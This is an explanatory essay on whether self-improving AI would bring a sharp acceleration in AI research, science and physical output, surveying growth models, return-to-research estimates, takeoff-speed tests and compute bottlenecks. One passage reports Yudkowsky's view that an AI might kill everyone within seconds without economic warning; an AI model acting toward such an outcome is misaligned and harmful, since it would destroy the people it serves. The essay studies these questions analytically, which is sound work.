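# Will self-improving AI bring a sharp break in research and manufacturing productivity?

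## What a sharp transition would be

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. A mild form of it already exists. Leading AI companies use their own best models to write code, filter training data and grade answers when building new models, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The dispute is over how strong the process can become and what effects it would have outside the AI companies.

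Those who expect a sharp transition rely on a chain of three claims:

1. AI systems take over the work of AI research, and that research then speeds itself up.
2. The resulting AI speeds up research in other fields, such as medicine, materials and energy.
3. Automated research and automated labour multiply physical output: machines, buildings, goods, electricity.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. The first claim could also fail even if a company handed all of its AI research to machines, because progress could still slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Toner and colleagues call this outcome a "fizzle".

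The workshop's participants disagreed on whether an acceleration in AI research would spread to other research. Some found it obvious that an AI system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought that companies would first have to gather data and adapt the system field by field, at great expense. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to two factors. The first is sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. The second is the need for serial experimentation. In many fields, even the best experts cannot reach an answer by reasoning alone and must run one trial before they can design the next. Simulation or automated laboratories may shorten that wait in some fields, but nobody yet knows how many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between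 "narrow" capabilities, which improve AI research, and "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could advance rapidly without broad ones keeping pace.

There is also a gap between research and physical output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that the skills of an automated AI researcher would transfer to the rest of science, but says that recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change in how industrial production occurs". However intelligent an AI is, it can't learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

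The links also depend on one another less than a chain implies. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, quoted by Cunningham (2026) in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would hasten that change but might not bring it about alone. Fast physical growth could therefore happen without runaway progress in AI research, if ordinary progress produced good enough robots.

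### From Good to the AI companies

The statistician I. J. Good made all three claims in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", which people would educate, teach about its own construction and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. An "explosive development in science" would follow, far faster than any before it. Medicine would make giant strides every month, and the main machines would design robots efficient enough to cause unemployment. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. An editor's note at the end of the essay added a reservation that still applies, which is that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

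The version people remember comes from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

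Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to make it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, each generation may improve on the last by less and less. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms. They argue that Good's explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if self-improvement depends on something that does not grow with it, such as computing power.

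Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with popularising, and perhaps coining, the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In a 2007 essay he described a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he later wrote with Anna Salamon and others, restates Good's argument and adds that machines that had made themselves smarter would spot further opportunities for improvement. By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking how much extra thinking ability a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in better minds, which is much the same question about returns that economists now ask.

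The AI companies describe something closer to a research organisation gradually replacing its staff with software than to the machine that rewrites itself in these accounts. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its report *Research acceleration* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* that he thinks the present speed of progress could last until recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes AI research will become automated from end to end. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he compares that moment to crossing a Rubicon "into a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

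### One phrase, several meanings

These people do not all mean the same thing by recursive self-improvement. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to signs Anthropic had reported of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". A month later Anthropic reserved it for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and added that no such system existed yet. The same evidence therefore counted as recursive self-improvement under Axios' definition but not under Anthropic's. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, which matches Anthropic's, from a "prosaic" one, meaning "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves".

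In a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of Cunningham's co-authors observe that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only where the feedback makes growth faster than exponential. Cunningham's paper avoids the phrase as a technical term for this reason. OpenAI writes of "full RSI" without defining it.

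The broad sense is safer because it doesn't specify how strong the loop is, but stronger claims then need their own names. Cunningham and colleagues use *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that AI progress speeds up even though human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs have stopped growing. An *intelligence explosion* usually means a dramatic acceleration driven by AI, with years of progress happening in months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so a model that rules out an explosion in their sense may still allow one in the usual sense.

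"Automated" can also mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can match human researchers at equal cost, whether or not anyone has replaced the humans. The analyst Ajeya Cotra separates three milestones, which could be years apart. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep a sector going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise productivity.

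### Productivity, level and growth

Productivity is output divided by input, and different measures count different inputs. *Labour productivity* is output per hour of human work. *Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment. Economists usually estimate its growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output. If a country doubles both its workers and its capital, and so doubles its output, its total factor productivity has not changed.

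In an *industrial explosion*, physical output would grow very fast once machines could build more machines without human labour. Output per human hour would rise sharply, but total factor productivity might hardly move, since most of the extra output would come from extra machines. A forecast of much greater output therefore does not necessarily imply better technology.

*Research productivity* is the progress made per unit of research effort, including work done by AI. If a field doubles its effort and advances at the same speed as before, its research productivity has halved. If a laboratory adds AI effort equal to a hundred times its existing effort and progresses ten times as fast, its research productivity has fallen by about nine tenths, even though its progress has accelerated.

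A productivity gain can take three forms over time. Output can jump once and then grow at its old pace, the growth rate can rise and stay higher, or the growth rate can keep rising. The table illustrates each path with simple arithmetic, starting from an output of 100. The figures are not forecasts.

| Path | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 2% a year | 122 | 200 | 244 |
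| The same, plus a one-time gain of 20% in the first five years | 146 | 240 | 293 |
| Growth rises to 4% a year and stays there | 148 | 395 | 584 |
| Growth starts at 2% and rises in proportion to output | 125 | 333 | 1,000 |

After ten years the one-time gain looks almost the same as the lasting rise, and the accelerating path looks almost the same as no change, so even good statistics from that decade could mislead in both directions. On the accelerating path each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so output would become infinite in year 50. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something has to stop the acceleration before then. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call such a path a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate also rises without limit but stays finite at every date.

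Whether a change is a jump in level also depends on which quantity you measure. If AI permanently doubles researchers' speed, the pace of research jumps once, but the technology they work on grows faster from then on, as long as the work does not become harder.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. At 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At 100% a year, it doubles in one year, or in about 8 months if the growth compounds continuously, because the doubling time is then the natural logarithm of 2 (0.69) divided by the growth rate. Definitions of an economic explosion fall between these two rates. William Nordhaus, an economist, sets the threshold at 20% a year, which doubles output in just under four years. Tom Davidson, who studies AI and growth, sets it at 30%, which doubles output in a little over two and a half years.

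### A test for "sharp"

Crossing a line such as 20% shows that growth has become fast, but not how suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of suddenness in 2018. He calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Kokotajlo quotes this test in an article for the research group AI Impacts and gives an extension, that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one.

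Output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year. Suppose world growth ran at 3%, 4%, 6% and 10% in successive years and then jumped to 100%. Output would have risen by only a quarter in the four years before the jump, well short of doubling, so the transition would count as fast. If growth in those four years were instead 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%, output would already have multiplied by 2.6, and the transition would count as slow. On a longer gradual path, output might double in sixteen years, then eight, four, two and one, and governments and firms would see growth of 9% a year well before 100%.

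Even a "slow" transition would therefore be fast by past standards. In Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, which lists past doublings of economic output, the shortest doubling took 15 years and the latest has taken more than 20. Kokotajlo looked for earlier cases in which output doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC and based on sparse records. A third possibility is that AI raises growth to 4% or 5% for decades but output never doubles within a year. The test doesn't cover this case, though many people who doubt a sharp transition expect something like it.

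There are two objections to the criterion. Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow about 5% a year, with no period of enormous growth, until an AI kills everyone within seconds. On that view, there would never be a warning in economic statistics, so a test that uses them measures the wrong thing. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, accepts the use of these statistics but argues that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on world output until it was nearly able to transform the economy, because the AI-driven part of output would be tiny until late.

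A reply under the post considers the case where AI can replace human labour completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the preceding four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output. With a little human growth, total output has already doubled in that time, so the transition is slow by Christiano's test. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as humans do, and total output has risen by little more than a tenth in the previous four years. The post's worry is therefore justified only when AI output grows by more than a factor of about three each year.

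Christiano's test concerns only world output. AI research could go through an intelligence explosion without meeting the test if the world economy kept growing at 3% a year. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill offer a standard that fits AI progress more closely, in which better software alone compresses several years of progress into one. Research in general has no agreed standard beyond Good's "far faster than has ever occurred before".

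Each of the three claims depends on different evidence. Growth theory gives the conditions under which AI research would accelerate by itself, and controlled tests and company records help show whether those conditions hold. For research in other fields, the relevant evidence is case studies that follow a result from the idea to an independent check. Engineering calculations indicate how fast factories could multiply, while construction records and national statistics show how fast physical output actually grows. The history of earlier technologies and surveys of experts provide less direct evidence on all three claims. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question about AI research early, because a lack of visible bottlenecks could equally mean that there are none or that research has not yet reached them.

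## When AI research that improves AI would accelerate

Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research effort, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Most models of an intelligence explosion represent both effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general.

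### The growth equation

In its simplest form the equation is:

rate of improvement = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for efficiency, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work of the same quality. E is research effort, which you can think of as the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate a given team can achieve falls by about 29% each time the technology doubles.

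Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ ÷ A^β. With human researchers, this rate falls as A rises unless effort rises too. It stays constant only when technology grows λ/β times as fast as effort. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Economists can therefore estimate r without knowing λ or β by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort over a period of steady progress.

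Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up only if this exponent is positive, which means λ is greater than β, or equivalently, r is above 1.

If λ is 0.6, a tenfold improvement in the technology can raise or lower its growth rate, depending on β. When β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and the growth rate is multiplied by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. When β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and the growth rate is multiplied by 10^−0.15, or about 0.71. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but only in the first do the extra AI researchers more than make up for it.

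r determines only the direction of the change, and the size of the change depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, r is again 1.2, but a tenfold improvement raises the growth rate by less than 5%.

### Estimates of the return to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, measured how quickly research gets harder. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. This means that β is above zero, but the loop still accelerates if β is less than λ. Better crops can't do research, so progress in agriculture never supplied its own researchers, but progress at an AI research company might.

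*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several direct estimates of r for software with a new one. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess in 2024. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, studied computer vision and language models. That same year, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range based on how fast efficiency had doubled in different domains.

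| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none | 1–4 |

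Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, though the ranges do not all have the same statistical basis. Most of the central values are above 1, so acceleration after full automation is somewhat more likely than not, if the equation is right and nothing else runs short.

The best-known use of these figures is in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper reports values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 and concludes that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

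The values of r are Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI, not new evidence. Two of the three 90% intervals, given in an endnote, extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

The year and a half comes from a calculation in the supplement. Chan and colleagues average across the three subfields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a gap of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that better software alone now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Growth is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, and adding up the shrinking intervals gives about 17 months.

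The weak point in this calculation is the value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but people who work in parallel usually get in each other's way. Tadepalli and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both keep λ at or below 1. With the same r, lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to 23, and lowering it to 0.6 lengthens them to about three years.

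Chan and colleagues themselves list further reasons for doubt. Computing power grew very fast over the period that the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the true r lower. The estimates also leave out most of what companies do to a model after its initial training, and including that work would make r higher. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who had published in a field, and that count depends on how the field is defined. Economists have also tested the equation only on technologies that grew by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

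### More researchers or better ones

The growth equation represents all research effort as a single number, which implies that enough weak researchers can always match one strong researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

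Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for AI progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI does plenty of work on its own tasks, but progress is limited by how fast humans finish theirs. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AIs doing research never grows.

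The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff. In continuously compounded terms, efficiency on a fixed set of tasks has grown by about 0.92 a year (roughly 2.5-fold) and staff at the leading companies by about 0.86 (roughly 2.4-fold), which gives a return of 1.07. To calculate the return on capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and counts only the part of its growth that came from software. An estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks then implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

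On these figures, capability is growing fast enough and efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect only what researchers have published so far.

The simulation is more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. Sustained acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Yet published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. The most relevant estimate, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, would alone raise the return from 1.07 to about 1.36, but it comes from a few openly available models over a short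 period. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though some of that decline comes from better hardware.

### How strong the loop is now

These models mostly describe what would happen after AI has taken over the research, or as it does so. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They test whether a small gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a larger one. The gain makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and the extra effort produces further gains in efficiency. Each of these three steps has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three elasticities exceeds 1.

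They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Its past relation to computing power suggests that 1% more algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which they enter as an elasticity of 6.5. For the return to research they use 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Nobody has measured the remaining step, from capability to research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be:

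1 × (effort gained per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The loop sustains itself only if one more index point raises research effort by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). An extra point requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort if the return is 1. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%.

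Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that using Claude gave them about a fourfold speed-up. If all of that speed-up came over those 16 points, each point added ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9%. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up.

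A loop of this strength would still more than double the progress that comes from steady growth in staff and chips. If 1% of progress from outside the loop leads to another 0.56%, and each further gain leads to another 56% as large, the total comes to about 2.3%. But progress would stop accelerating once staff and chips stopped growing.

The comparison of the 9% speed-up with the 15% threshold is fragile because the return to research is the least well supported of the numbers that Cunningham and colleagues had data for. The studies they cite estimate algorithmic progress at anywhere from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If progress is tenfold while research inputs triple, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which the reported speed-up would already exceed. If progress is 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold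 lately, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would raise the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high. It is based on what staff said about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Even an accurate figure for staff would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also depends on computing power, which does not quadruple when people work four times faster. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the first eight points had made work 1.5 times as fast and the last eight had brought the rest of the speed-up, each of the later points would have been worth about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is increasing, and they do not rule out the loop crossing the threshold soon.

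The remaining input, 6.5, is based on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as a matching increase in training computing power would. Some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs, so this assumption could be wrong if companies stopped adding chips.

The loop may also cross the threshold and later fall back below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some improvements also have their own limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast. Progress might therefore be rapid in work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and then slow down when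 only harder problems remain, such as designing a new kind of model.

### Loops through other research and through investment

The analysis so far covers only AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the growth equation to many fields of research at once, which brings in the second and third claims of the chain. In the model, progress and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. For instance, AI software might help engineers design better chips, which would then run more AI researchers. Besides this loop between research fields, the model includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

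Feedback loops that are too weak to produce accelerating gains separately can do so together. Suppose a 1% gain in either software or chips leads to a further 0.7% gain in the same field and 0.4% in the other. With software alone, the gains would shrink each round, from 1% to 0.7%, then 0.49%, then 0.34%. But if both fields gain 1%, each then gains another 1.1%, with 0.7% coming from its own progress and 0.4% from the other's, so the gains grow each round. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds the same pattern among companies that learn from each other. An industry can be self-amplifying even if none of its companies would be on its own.

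Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they assumed that software research was already fully automated, along with 5% of the tasks in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years, which is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Their finding that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent the explosion holds only if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

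The economic loop could in principle run without better algorithms. More capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more computing power, which is used to train more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small version already operates inside AI companies, where revenue from better models pays for chips, although outside investors still provide most of the money. Determining whether the loop could sustain an acceleration across a whole economy would require estimates of five more elasticities. They found little direct evidence on one of the most important, the effect of AI capability on national output.

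These loops also run at very different speeds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately. A better chip design must first be manufactured, and making more chips may require new factories, so Chan and colleagues expect each round of a hardware loop to take years. A hardware loop could be well past the threshold and still take a long time to produce much growth.

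### Explosive growth that is not sharp

Growth can be explosive in the mathematical sense even if its rate rises very slowly. Under the growth equation, the time needed for any chosen increase is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (λ − β). The table takes Chan and colleagues' figure of one doubling every 4.5 months as the starting pace and shows how long that pace would take to rise tenfold, and how much better the software would have to be by then.

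| λ | β | r | Time until the pace is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 23 months | about 3,700-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 5 years | ten billion-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.07 | 12 years | 10^25-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 25 years | 10^50-fold |

All five rows are explosive in the mathematical sense, but only the first two look like an intelligence explosion. In the last two, the software would almost certainly reach some physical limit before the pace rose tenfold. Chan and colleagues accept that such limits must eventually push r below 1, though nobody knows how much room for improvement is left. Progress in the lower rows would still be fast, but it would not speed up much from one year to the next. Software that doubles every 4.5 months improves more than sixfold a year.

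Acceleration near the threshold is even harder to see because each improvement takes time to feed back into research. Burtsev describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for an infection. If a gain in research ability leads to a gain 1.2 times as large in the next development cycle, the gains take almost four cycles to double. With six-month cycles, that is nearly two years, and adding chips or staff cannot shorten this unless the cycle becomes shorter. The loop could therefore become self-amplifying well before anyone could distinguish the effect from ordinary progress.

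Ord points out that a company has to train, test and deploy a new AI system before that system can help build the next one, whereas the growth equation assumes that every gain helps research immediately. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so AI can't become infinitely capable by any date, however large the gains are.

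Growth can become unlimited in finite time only if the cycles shrink fast enough that their lengths add up to a finite total. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the cycles instead lasted 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they would still shrink toward zero, but their total length would have no limit and growth would stay finite at every date. The size of the gain in each cycle hardly matters, because even adding the same amount each time produces unlimited growth if the cycles shrink fast enough.

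Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can shrink this far. Some cycles are short, such as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around itself, but they improve only a small part of what makes a good researcher, and their gains would soon run out. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making equipment takes decades. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can now last three months or more, although companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

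Suppose each cycle doubles efficiency, the first takes a year and each later one is 10% shorter. With no minimum length, infinitely many cycles would fit into ten years, and growth would then become infinite. If no cycle can be shorter than three months, the acceleration ends after a little under eight years, and efficiency then doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year. Ord expects growth to follow roughly this pattern, speeding up while automation shortens the cycle, then holding at a fast, steady rate, and finally levelling off as AI nears some limit.

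This makes an explosion in the strict, infinite sense much less likely, but not a change that is sharp in the ordinary sense. A sixteenfold yearly improvement is eight times the yearly improvement at the start of the example. If each three-month cycle brought a tenfold gain, efficiency would rise ten thousandfold in a year without the cycle getting shorter. The sharpness of the change depends on the shortest possible cycle and the gain per cycle. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their cycle times.

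He also warns that whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained a roughly constant number of rating points a year, but because the rating scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Likewise, efficiency could accelerate while a capability index rose in a straight line, so a model of efficiency doesn't by itself forecast how fast AI becomes better at science or engineering.

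### A sharp speed-up with r below 1

The pace of AI progress could also jump without any self-sustaining acceleration. When a company hands its research over to AI, research effort may rise enormously in a short time. Under the growth equation, this speeds up progress whatever the value of r. The value of r determines whether the pace then rises further or declines.

Suppose software has been doubling in efficiency once a year, and automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight. With λ = 0.6, the pace rises by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and the pace starts to decline immediately. Even so, the next ten doublings take only about 13 months instead of ten years, and the pace is then still more than five times the old one. It returns to its former level after about nine years, when the software is a hundred million times more efficient, if physical limits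 allow that much.

Ten years of progress in 13 months would count as an intelligence explosion in the usual sense, so the "fizzle" that Toner and colleagues describe could begin with a very large burst. Burtsev's model allows for something similar, since a company with a great deal of research effort can progress rapidly even if each gain contributes less and less to the next.

Some estimates of the increase in research effort are far larger than a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of research tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ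 thousands of human researchers. But the calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also leaves out the computing power that the AI researchers' experiments would need.

The size of the jump depends heavily on λ, and economists have never observed research teams growing a hundredfold overnight. If λ is 0.3 and r is still 0.8, the pace rises only fourfold, and the ten doublings take a little over three years. Limits on computing power and on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel would reduce the jump further.

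A gradual handover would spread out the acceleration. If research effort grew a hundredfold over ten years instead of overnight, with λ = 0.6, the extra effort would raise the pace of progress by about 32% a year, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would offset part of that increase.

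## How scarce inputs could hold the loop back

AI research needs computing power to run experiments, in addition to thinking. A company that gains a million AI researchers does not gain any chips for their experiments. Whether the loop can still accelerate depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for the inputs that stay scarce.

### A formula for scarcity

Economists usually describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research with two inputs, each set to 1 at today's level, it reads:

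pace of progress = [s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of thinking, by people or AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments. s is the share of today's research spending that goes on thinking. The exponent ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

If ρ is positive, the elasticity is above 1 and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of computing power. If ρ is zero, the elasticity is exactly 1, and each doubling of L speeds up progress by the same percentage, however large L already is. If ρ is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarce input sets a ceiling. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and with K still at 1 the formula reduces to:

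highest possible pace = (1 − s)^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for an even split between thinking and computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model, and the ceiling is much lower with that share.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling if thinking is half of costs | Ceiling if thinking is a third of costs |
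|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times today's pace | 58 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 times | 15 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

A ρ of −0.4 matches one estimate for workers and machines in American manufacturing. If the same value also held for AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Progress would then slow down, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow. With a fixed stock of chips, even a very high return to research (r) would not prevent this slowdown.

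### Computing power for experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure this elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to pay, a company that can easily replace employees with computing will buy much more computing per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will not. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing.

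In the simpler version of their model, research needs computing power of any kind. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so thinking can easily replace computing and the loop faces no ceiling. In the "frontier experiments" version, research needs experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

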